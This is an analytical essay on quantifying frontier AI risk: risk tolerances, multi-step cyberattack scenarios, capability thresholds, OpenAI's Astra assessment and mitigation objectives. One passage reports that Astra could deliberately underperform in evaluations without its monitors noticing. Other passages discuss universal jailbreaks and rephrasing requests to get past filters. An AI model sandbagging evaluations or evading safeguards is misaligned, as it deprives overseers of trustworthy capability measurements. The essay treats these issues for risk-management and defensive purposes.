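The error tends to grow with the number of steps. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give a total of about 1 in 1,000. But if getting through the first step shows that the attacker is competent, and the chance at each later step is therefore 90%, the total is about 1 in 5. Breaking a scenario into many steps can make a danger look tiny if the analyst forgets that the attackers who reach the later steps are the more competent ones.

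Completing one step can also make the next one harder. For example, an attacker who breaks in clumsily may alert the defenders. In that case, multiplying averages overstates the risk.

In the fictional example, the word "then" in the table means that the second and third probabilities are conditional on success in the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues also ask their experts for conditional probabilities. They expect the benchmark score to account for some of the correlation between steps, since an AI model that is good at one technical step is probably good at others. But their risk models treat each step as either a success or a failure, so an attacker who gets in but leaves traces counts as successful, even though those traces may matter later.

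Correlation between scenarios is less of a problem, because the expected numbers of attacks can be added even if the scenarios tend to happen together, as long as the developer doesn't count the same attack under two scenarios.

### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues applied the method to all nine of their scenarios, following a general procedure that a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes in full. They calculated the expected damage per year from the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. For the steps of each attack, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords.

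They first used reports from police, government agencies and security companies to estimate the risk in a world without useful AI. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They considered two levels of ability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was a model that could solve every task they had selected. Today's models are probably closer to the second.

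At the October 2025 level, AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates at the higher level were well above these. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it raised the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by state hackers, AI at the October 2025 level seemed to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues' explanation was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop probably comes from how they obtained their numbers. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and a language model simulated several experts to produce the estimates for the rest. The model often gave narrower ranges than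 the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

For the one scenario that both groups estimated, ransomware against small companies, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times larger. The fictional developer's estimate and its tolerance also differ by a factor of ten. An estimate that can shift this much depending on who supplies the inputs can't show that a model is within its limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

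A developer with a tolerance like the fictional one, which counts only attacks costing more than $500 million, would also have trouble using SaferAI's risk models. The models give expected damage per year, which doesn't distinguish between many small attacks and a few enormous ones. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given amount of damage, and suggest estimating extreme damage separately.

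Comparisons within a scenario are more useful for now. Murray and colleagues divide the increase in risk among its causes in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which each grew. In the fictional example, breaking in accounts for 23% of the model's effect and the other two steps for about 39% each. The developer can use these shares to decide where to look for better evidence, and they would still hold if the number of attempts were wrong by half.

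The risk models also leave out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, partly because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders catch up, the estimates are too high.

### Rough numbers and no numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment that is meant to cover every kind of danger from an AI system. This breadth makes it less precise than SaferAI's detailed models of nine cyberattacks. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they imagine that this one feature is as strong as it could plausibly become while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would then be possible. They consider harm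 from an AI that is good at something dangerous, harm from one that makes mistakes, and combinations of the two.

Assessors then trace the path from the feature to the harm, working forward with event trees and backward with fault trees. They choose a broad probability band and one of six severity levels. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact numbers for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. They also require assessors to write down the assumptions and evidence behind each choice.

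Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they limit what an assessment can decide. If each band spans a factor of ten, a band from 3% to 30% would put the fictional developer's unrestricted model far over the 1% limit. With a band from 0.3% to 3%, the developer couldn't tell whether the model was over the limit, because the limit falls inside the band. Combining steps adds to the uncertainty, and the product of three such bands can span a factor of a thousand. The method is therefore better for finding and ranking dangers than for showing that a model is just within a tolerance. It had also received little practical testing when the paper appeared, since the spreadsheet that implements it was still in its first user tests.

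Meta uses scenarios without any probabilities. Its framework describes the process as workshops with experts, who look for new catastrophic outcomes and ways to reach them. Meta then designs tests of whether a model could contribute. An outcome has to meet four criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that Meta can identify a path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path.
- Its effects would be catastrophic.
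- It is impossible today without general-purpose AI.
- The damage would be immediate or impossible to repair.

The framework lists twelve threat scenarios. In one of the cyber scenarios, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find, and does this far more cheaply or quickly than is possible without frontier AI. For each scenario, Meta gives examples of abilities a model would need, such as reliably finding flaws in large, real-world programs. Meta withholds the detailed steps while it works out how to balance openness against security, which is reasonable because someone could use a complete scenario as a plan to cause the harm it describes.

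Meta defines the harm, the actors and the routes, but doesn't calculate the risk. Its decision depends on whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. This rule could miss a model that helps a little with all twelve scenarios. If each contribution added 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the total would be 2.4 points, even though no single contribution looks substantial. Meta says that it combines its assessments across scenarios, but it doesn't explain how small contributions would add up to a threshold.

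### What an experiment can say about a step

Most step probabilities come from expert judgement, but experiments can sometimes replace some of it. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another group attempts it without. Murray and colleagues would ideally use such studies for their own estimates, but they point out that the studies are expensive, can test only models that already exist, and are impossible for some attackers, such as a state's best hackers, whom nobody can recruit.

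The largest public study of this kind in a biology laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and had 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues assigned 77 to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial suits an estimate of the risk before safeguards.

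Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is far too wide to prove that the models didn't help. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Suppose a biological scenario includes this laboratory work as a step, with a baseline probability of 6.6%. The trial results would then be compatible with any probability from about 1.6% to 17% for the same step with AI.

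Whether this is good enough depends on the tolerance. The trial is reassuring about novices using these AI models if a developer would stay within its limit even with a fivefold increase at this step, but if a doubling would break the limit, the trial can't show whether the developer is within it. By the usual formula, a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. In the fictional cyber example, the total rose sixfold even though no step more than doubled. A trial of this size at each step would probably have detected the rise from 0.2 to 0.4 but missed the other two.

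Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance. But it makes better use of the data, because so few people completed the whole sequence. Assuming that AI had no effect would mean ignoring most of what the trial found, so a risk assessor would do well to use 1.42 as a central estimate and test what happens at 2.62.

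The trial also shows why a test score is a poor substitute for the probability that someone completes a step. Language models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These findings apply to models from mid-2025. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people may have become better at using them, so the upper limit of 2.62 can't be assumed to hold for newer models. If a developer's baseline is the tools available on 1 January 2026, it would include the tested models, so the trial would help fill in the "without the model" column but provide little evidence about a model released later.

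The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so the result applies to people who already have one. Obtaining equipment and materials would be an earlier step with its own probability. Most participants were also undergraduates with a fixed number of hours, whereas a determined attacker might keep trying for a year.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

The main objection to this method is that the formula adds up only the listed scenarios. If nobody has thought of an attack, the calculation in effect gives it a probability of zero. Murray and colleagues concede that entirely new AI-enabled threats would need a different approach. Meta admits in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario.

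An incomplete list of scenarios is much better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. The fictional developer's single scenario already puts its unrestricted model at ten times the tolerance. Further scenarios could only strengthen the case for safeguards, so the developer doesn't need a complete list to decide that safeguards are necessary. Omissions matter more when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. If the listed scenarios add 0.8 percentage points of risk and the limit is 1, a single forgotten scenario adding 0.3 points would put the total over the limit.

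To find scenarios that analysts have missed, Campos and colleagues want developers and outside experts to test models without restricting themselves to known categories of risk, which they call open-ended red teaming. In their example, analysts may have assumed that a model can help with biological weapons only if it learned the relevant facts in training. If the model can read very long texts, a user can supply those facts, and the analysts have to revise their scenarios. Such tests can add missing scenarios to the list, but they can't show that the list is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues note that a model may have a dangerous ability that testers failed to bring out.

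Developers can also learn from real incidents. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest consulting public databases of AI risks and incidents, and Meta includes serious incidents and near misses among its sources for new threats. A developer could check how many of last year's recorded AI-assisted attacks fit one of its scenarios. If a third of them don't, the list of scenarios has a serious gap. Passing this check wouldn't show that the list is complete, because attackers publish little, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and the rare disasters that a tolerance is meant to prevent may not have happened yet.

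Meta thinks many of the possible harms from loss of control are unforeseeable, so it looks at the safeguards that many paths to disaster would have to get past, such as the ability to monitor an AI system while it runs, instead of listing the harms. If nearly every path requires monitoring to fail, an estimate of the probability of that failure also covers paths that nobody has described. This is probably the best answer to the objection where it applies. It works less well for cyberattacks, because criminals can reach their victims in many ways, and the only safeguard those ways share is the developer's own restrictions on using the model.

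The developer also needs to make an explicit allowance for scenarios it hasn't thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues call for an "ample buffer" in the assessed risk but don't suggest a size. A developer could reserve a fifth of its tolerance, which would leave 0.8 percentage points for the scenarios on its list. A fifth is arbitrary, but leaving out the allowance amounts to setting it at zero, which is almost certainly too low. The developer's own record is a better starting point. If the scenarios it discovered last year raised its risk estimate by a quarter, it should expect the ones missing from this year's list to add about as much.

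## Choosing capability thresholds

The fictional developer has found that its newest model, without restrictions, would add about ten times the risk it accepts. For later models, it wants to know earlier, ideally during training, when a model needs safeguards, so it looks for a test score that marks this point. To find the score, it works backwards through its scenario, asking how much it can let the risk grow, which step of the attack a model could make easier, what ability that would take, and which test measures that ability.

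### Working backwards from the scenario

Without the model, the scenario gives 0.02 expected attacks per year. The tolerance allows about one more percentage point, for a total of 0.03, so the product may grow by a factor of at most 1.5. Suppose a model helps only with the second step, getting from the first infected computer to the central systems, and raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.3. The scenario then gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.03 expected attacks per year, which reaches the limit. The capability threshold must therefore be set below the ability that produces this increase.

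The formula multiplies the probabilities, so raising one step's probability raises the total by the same factor. If attackers already succeed at a step nine times out of ten, even perfect help raises the total by only 11%. If they succeed two times out of ten, help can raise it up to fivefold. But a step can also be unlikely for reasons that a model can't change, such as needing a bribed employee. The developer picks the second step as its bottleneck because it has room to improve, depends on technical skill, and can take place in a laboratory copy of a company's network.

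The developer builds 400 exercises. In each one, the model starts on one infected computer and has to reach the central server without human help. Specialists then estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete the second step with a model at each score. All the numbers are fictional:

| Exercises solved | Chance at the second step | Expected attacks per year | Added risk, in percentage points |
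|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or fewer | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.024 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.040 | 2.0 |

Campos and colleagues suggest starting with the risk. They would ask specialists which task a model must succeed at to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points, the same increase as from 0.2 to 0.3 in the example. Scores on a benchmark made of such tasks have a real-world meaning from the start. Most existing benchmarks measure general skill, so someone has to work out afterwards what a given score means for risk.

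Some companies also reason backwards from harm, but without estimating probabilities. According to METR, Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model needs to follow them. Meta does much the same with its threat scenarios. Such a threshold marks the point where harm becomes possible, which may come well before the risk reaches the tolerance. Setting the threshold there is cautious, but this method doesn't measure how far the risk is below the tolerance.

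### Leaving room for error

In the example, the risk reaches the tolerance at a score of 70%. A threshold at 70% would leave no room for error, so the developer adds a safety margin. It first sets aside a fifth of its tolerance for scenarios it hasn't thought of. This leaves 0.8 percentage points, which the risk reaches at a score of 60%.

The developer then subtracts 10 points for errors in testing. Five of those points allow for the choice of exercises, since a different set would have given a slightly different score. With 400 exercises, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. With 50 exercises, the uncertainty would be about 14 points. The other 5 points allow for attackers who get more out of the model than the testers did.

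The developer subtracts another 10 points for growth between tests. Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points a month during training, the developer tests monthly, and its safeguards take another month to prepare. In the worst case, the model crosses the threshold just after a test, and its score rises by 10 points before the safeguards are ready. The developer therefore sets its capability threshold at 40%. If it tested every three months, the delay could reach four months, so the allowance would be 20 points and the threshold 30%. Frequent testing is worth the expense because it allows a higher threshold.

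Campos and colleagues recommend that developers shorten the delay by preparing safeguards before training begins. Developers can predict which thresholds a planned model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Campos and colleagues also recommend regular tests to check these predictions. Meta compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, and decides when to run further tests based on how the model's progress compares with expectations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that must comply with the EU's Code of Practice. Its imaginary developer runs light tests at some points and full evaluations at others, and widens its safety margins when it is less certain of the results.

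The 40% threshold is weak because it covers only one step. At 40%, the second step is 1.2 times as likely to succeed as before, and the total can rise to only 1.4 times its old value before the listed scenarios use up their 0.8 points. The other steps and the number of attempts can therefore add a combined increase of only about a sixth. The developer's newest model easily exceeds that because it helps with every step. So the developer will also treat the threshold as crossed if its estimate for all the steps together exceeds 0.4 percentage points, even if the model solves fewer than 40% of the exercises.

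### Changes outside the model

A threshold can become too high even if the model doesn't change. If cheap new attack tools doubled the number of attempts to 20 a year, a model that scored exactly 40% would add 0.8 percentage points of risk instead of 0.4. The safety margin would be gone, even if the developer excluded all attacks that would have happened without its model.

Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to set thresholds on external indicators too, such as the use of language models in cybercrime and changes in the software that people connect to them. The fictional developer could recalculate its capability threshold whenever the estimated number of serious attempts rises above 12 a year. After release, it can also look for misuse in its usage logs. These logs are more direct evidence of real harm than any test score, but they show misuse only after it has begun, and they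 don't cover people who run a stolen or downloaded copy of the model.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test score shows what the testers managed to get out of the model, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. Campos and colleagues want testers to aim for an upper bound by putting in as much effort as likely attackers would, including letting the model use more computing power while it works on a problem.

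The number of attempts alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold such as "40% of exercises". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each exercise on one attempt. With three independent attempts, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same hard exercises. But an attacker who can easily retry would still have a success rate much closer to 66% than to 30%. The threshold is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies the number of attempts, the time, the tools and the human help allowed.

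Meta typically tests a version of the model without safety measures and adds the tools available in the planned deployment. Using only those tools is reasonable for a model that stays on Meta's servers, but they are a poor guide for one that Meta releases openly or that someone steals, because whoever has it can add others. OpenAI ran its cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a less restricted version of the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the results reflect the access the company gives people doing defensive security work, and that the ordinary version is more restricted.

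Better tools and more attempts don't help if a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this in evaluations without its monitors noticing. Testers had pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result isn't evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted. Still, a developer that relies on a low score from such a model needs separate evidence that the score is genuine.

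### How developers word their thresholds

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, and the table gives the main examples. The wording for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Magic and Anthropic comes from METR's December 2025 survey, though Anthropic's is from an older version of its policy. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Danger | Threshold |
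|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biological and chemical | "Meaningful" help that enables novices to create known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Biological and chemical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole production process without a human |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
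| OpenAI, High | AI self-improvement | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | CBRN | "Meaningful uplift" for a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or for an expert with a new one |
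| Magic | Biological | A non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert can make a new biological threat |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons |
| Meta, version 2 | All three of its areas | "Substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| METR's example | Cyber | Solves, half the time, attack tasks that take a median expert eight hours |

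OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, regrets the removal of the 2023 version's Low and Medium levels. It concedes that these levels triggered little, but says they were part of a scale that let people compare models and discuss how dangerous each one was. With only two levels, a model just above High and a model just below Critical get the same label. A published test score would show the difference between them and how much of the safety margin remains.

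Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" cause a more basic problem because reviewers can interpret them differently. In the fictional example, a model that scores 60% raises the chance of completing the second step from 0.2 to 0.28. One reviewer could call this a modest gain of eight percentage points, and another could call it a serious increase of 40%. Without a stated tolerance, neither is wrong, and a company that wants to release the model will probably agree with the first.

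Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of AI risk is young. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, instead requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's law requires companies to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but the passage METR quotes doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable.

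The cyber tier in METR's example comes close to meeting the Code's requirements. It describes a model that can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire human experts, and it uses an eight-hour test to measure this capability. Anyone with suitable tasks and data on how long experts take could run the test and get roughly the same answer. But the test doesn't measure cost, and METR doesn't derive the eight hours from a risk tolerance. The test also covers only full automation. A model that can do seven hours of the work and then gets stuck would fail, yet it could be extremely useful to a criminal who can do the last hour. METR acknowledges that companies may want additional tiers for help given to human attackers, and it offers the whole document as an illustration that doesn't necessarily reflect its view of an ideal framework.

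OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is harder to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests. To measure the criterion directly, OpenAI would first have to find out how much a good human assistant speeds up its researchers. A model reaches the comparable tier in METR's example either by succeeding half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or by making researchers more than twice as fast. These criteria can easily give different results. Suppose a researcher completes ten experiments a month alone and fourteen with a human assistant. A model that brings the total to fourteen would meet OpenAI's criterion but fall well short of doubling the researcher's speed.

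OpenAI's wording may also change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still used the existing Critical level when it assessed Astra in September.

A sensible threshold would combine a written description of the danger with a score on a named test. The description would still apply when the test becomes obsolete, and the score would determine whether a particular model has reached the threshold. The company would also need to say in advance who may replace the test and how they must show that the new one is at least as strict.

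### When tests stop being informative

OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber abilities in stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

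OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires, and because the tasks used published flaws, Astra might have seen the solutions in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

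Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack could run commands on the computer once someone opened a single file. The operating system attack gave an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't match the definition exactly. The first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, and its published examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether an ability shown on two difficult targets would carry over to others. It cautiously judged that it would, which is the right choice when the alternative is to wait until more targets are compromised.

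OpenAI made the announcement on 7 August, only days after the evaluations that prompted it, and immediately paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. Its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so some of that work was already running without the required safeguards when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. A threshold with a safety margin would have triggered these controls earlier, at a capability level between those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

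A saturated test, one on which the best models score close to the maximum, can still show that a model has crossed a lower threshold. If the fictional developer's next model solves 98% of the exercises, it has crossed the 40% threshold. But the developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is below some higher threshold, or to estimate how strong the safeguards must be. It needs a harder test before the current one saturates, and Astra's perfect score suggests that developers should start building the replacement while the best models still fail many of the tasks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has no level above Critical, so the company has no further cyber threshold there to signal the next change.

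Biological risks pose a similar difficulty, because a decisive test would involve people making dangerous organisms. In 2025, the companies behind Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think decided that these models might have reached their biological thresholds and applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. METR's example builds on those decisions by treating any model with similar scores on biological tests as having reached the tier, unless new evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise.

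This rule is practical, since a developer can apply it in an afternoon, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do without safeguards. A study like the trial by Hong and colleagues could overturn the presumption, but that trial's results were too uncertain to do so. The rule's weakness is that it defines danger by the scores of three companies' models, even though the companies were unsure whether those models were dangerous. If the companies were too cautious, every later developer that applies the rule will be too.

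Precaution also becomes more disruptive at higher thresholds. A false alarm at a lower threshold may mean filters that inconvenience some biologists, while one at the highest may mean stopping a training run. If developers can never rule anything out, a threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and people under commercial pressure will start to ignore it. The fictional developer avoids some of this by building a margin for error into the threshold. A model that scores 37% might really be at 42%, but the margin already allows for this, so the developer can compare the unadjusted score with 40% without arguing about each result.

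### Is a test score too far from real harm?

Even if all of this arithmetic is right, solving exercises may have little to do with causing harm. Exercises have a clear goal and no defenders who notice the intruder. In biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues found a similar gap between written tests and laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a model can have a worrying capability without harm resulting in the setting where people use it.

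The Forum replies that crossing a capability threshold only signals a need for closer assessment and possibly stronger protection. If the alarm is false, the company loses some time and money. This is a good answer to the worry that high scores exaggerate the danger, but it doesn't help with low scores, which a company may use to justify releasing a model without safeguards.

The best protection against being misled by a low score is to choose tests that are easier than the real attack. If a model can't get through a copied network with no defenders, even with good tools and many attempts, it probably can't get through a real one by itself. Failing a test that is harder than the attack is much less reassuring, as the eight-hour tasks show, because a criminal may need help with only part of the work. The fictional developer's exercises are easier than reality because there are no defenders,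 but harder because the model works alone. The developer could let a moderately skilled person work with the model in some of the exercises to fix the latter problem.

This makes the test more useful as a warning, but it doesn't establish that a score of 60% means a probability of 0.28. A company that converts scores to probabilities this way should be ready to lower its threshold if real incidents suggest the estimates were too low.

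OpenAI has since proposed a measure that is even further from harm. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company suggests that AI developers agree on shared capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word (or part of a word) that came next, and n is the number of words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". To go beyond the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

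Perplexity takes few resources to measure throughout training, and it doesn't jump from failure to a perfect score the way results on a set of hacking tasks can. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

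Perplexity misses these gains, which is a serious problem for a capability threshold. Two systems built on the same model have the same perplexity even if one has far better hacking tools. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish a model that is good at cyberattacks from one that is good at poetry. It would work better as a signal for when to test. The fictional developer could run its 400 exercises each time a model's perplexity falls by a set amount, and base its decision about safeguards on the results.

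## Choosing mitigation objectives

The fictional developer's newest model needs safeguards, and an engineer proposes a filter that blocks suspicious requests. The filter is a measure, and installing it doesn't guarantee any particular reduction in risk, because it might stop only one attacker in three. A mitigation objective specifies the result the safeguards must achieve, such as denying the model's help to at least 95% of attempted attacks.

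Campos and colleagues want developers to decide how much mitigation they need before choosing how to achieve it. A developer that installs a filter first and measures its effect afterwards will be tempted to call any result good enough. A mitigation objective also expresses the combined effect of several safeguards in one number, so the developer can swap one filter for a better one without redoing its risk estimate.

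METR's example framework requires only effort for one threshold and sets a mitigation objective for another. Before releasing a model that crosses the cyber threshold, its imaginary developer must add "best-effort" filters and train the model to refuse harmful requests. A developer can meet this requirement just by trying. For biological and chemical weapons, the developer must also verify that thousands of hours of testing by people posing as attackers can't uncover a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. This requirement is an objective because the safeguards can fail the test.

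Published frameworks rarely set numerical objectives for their mitigations. When the Future of Life Institute compared them in November 2025, Anthropic required its safeguards to be robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse but gave no numerical threshold, and Meta had no mitigation objectives corresponding to its capability thresholds.

### From the tolerance to a number

According to the developer's scenario, the unrestricted model would add about 0.10 expected attacks per year. Suppose safeguards deny the model's help to a share *e* of attempts, and that attackers without its help do no better than before. Then:

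added risk = 0.10 × (1 − e)

The limit is 0.01, so 1 − e can be at most 0.1, and e must be at least 90%. In general, if T is the tolerance and R is the risk that the unrestricted model would add, the safeguards must achieve:

e ≥ 1 − T / R

The formula expresses the three-way relation between tolerance, capability and safeguards that Campos and colleagues describe. With the fictional tolerance of 0.01, the minimum rises like this:

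| Expected attacks per year that the unrestricted model adds | Minimum share of attempts denied |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.20 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 98% |

The step from 90% to 95% looks small, but it halves the number of attackers who get through.

The developer sets its objective at 95%. Reserving a fifth of its tolerance for unforeseen scenarios already raises the requirement to 92%, and the rest of the margin covers errors in the estimates. At 95%, the added risk is 0.005, half the limit, so the objective would still be sufficient if the unrestricted model were twice as dangerous as the developer thinks. That is a small margin, given that Murray and colleagues found tenfold differences between human and simulated experts.

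By the same relation, safeguards that stop 95% of attempts will not keep a later model within the limit if it would add more than 0.20 expected attacks without restrictions. The developer therefore needs a second capability threshold below that point, with a stricter mitigation objective.

The 95% in the formula must be the share of attempted attacks that are stopped, but most tests measure the share of requests that are blocked. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of harmful requests, and an attacker can rephrase a request 20 times. If the tries are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep this attacker's chance at 5%, the filter would have to block 99.7% of requests. The share of requests blocked can also understate the protection, because an attack that needs ten answers is harder to complete than one that needs a single answer.

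Some attempts are also more dangerous than others. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from an expert group, and these attempts account for half the added risk. Safeguards that stop all the others but none of these deny help to 90% of attempts, yet leave 0.05 expected attacks per year, five times the limit. Skilled attackers are also the most likely to get past a filter, so the developer should weight each attempt by the risk it carries.

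### Security, deployment and positive evidence of safety

Campos and colleagues distinguish three kinds of objective. The first concerns the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters.

The usual scale for security comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, and defines five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against organised cybercriminals and malicious insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target.

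METR's imaginary developer must reach level 3 before it develops a model that crosses its cyber or biological threshold. This timing makes sense because thieves can steal a model even if the company never releases it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For Anthropic, it promises only protections at least as strong as the company's existing ones. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, but acknowledged that companies don't publish this.

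A security level ranks defences without giving a probability of theft. Two companies at level 3 can face very different risks if one has a model that many more criminals want. Campos and colleagues accept security levels where developers can't measure security on a continuous scale, provided that outsiders audit the result. Without an audit, a company's claim is weak evidence of its security. In 2025, xAI claimed that its security would stop a "motivated non-state actor", and AI Lab Watch found this implausible because the company offered no evidence.

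The fictional developer can't ignore theft, because theft counts against the same tolerance as misuse of the deployed model. Campos and colleagues compare this tolerance to a budget. Suppose there is a 5% chance per year that thieves steal the weights and make them available to every criminal group for the whole year. If safeguards otherwise stop 95% of attempts, the added risk is 0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05), or 0.00975. That uses almost the entire limit and leaves almost nothing for forgotten scenarios.

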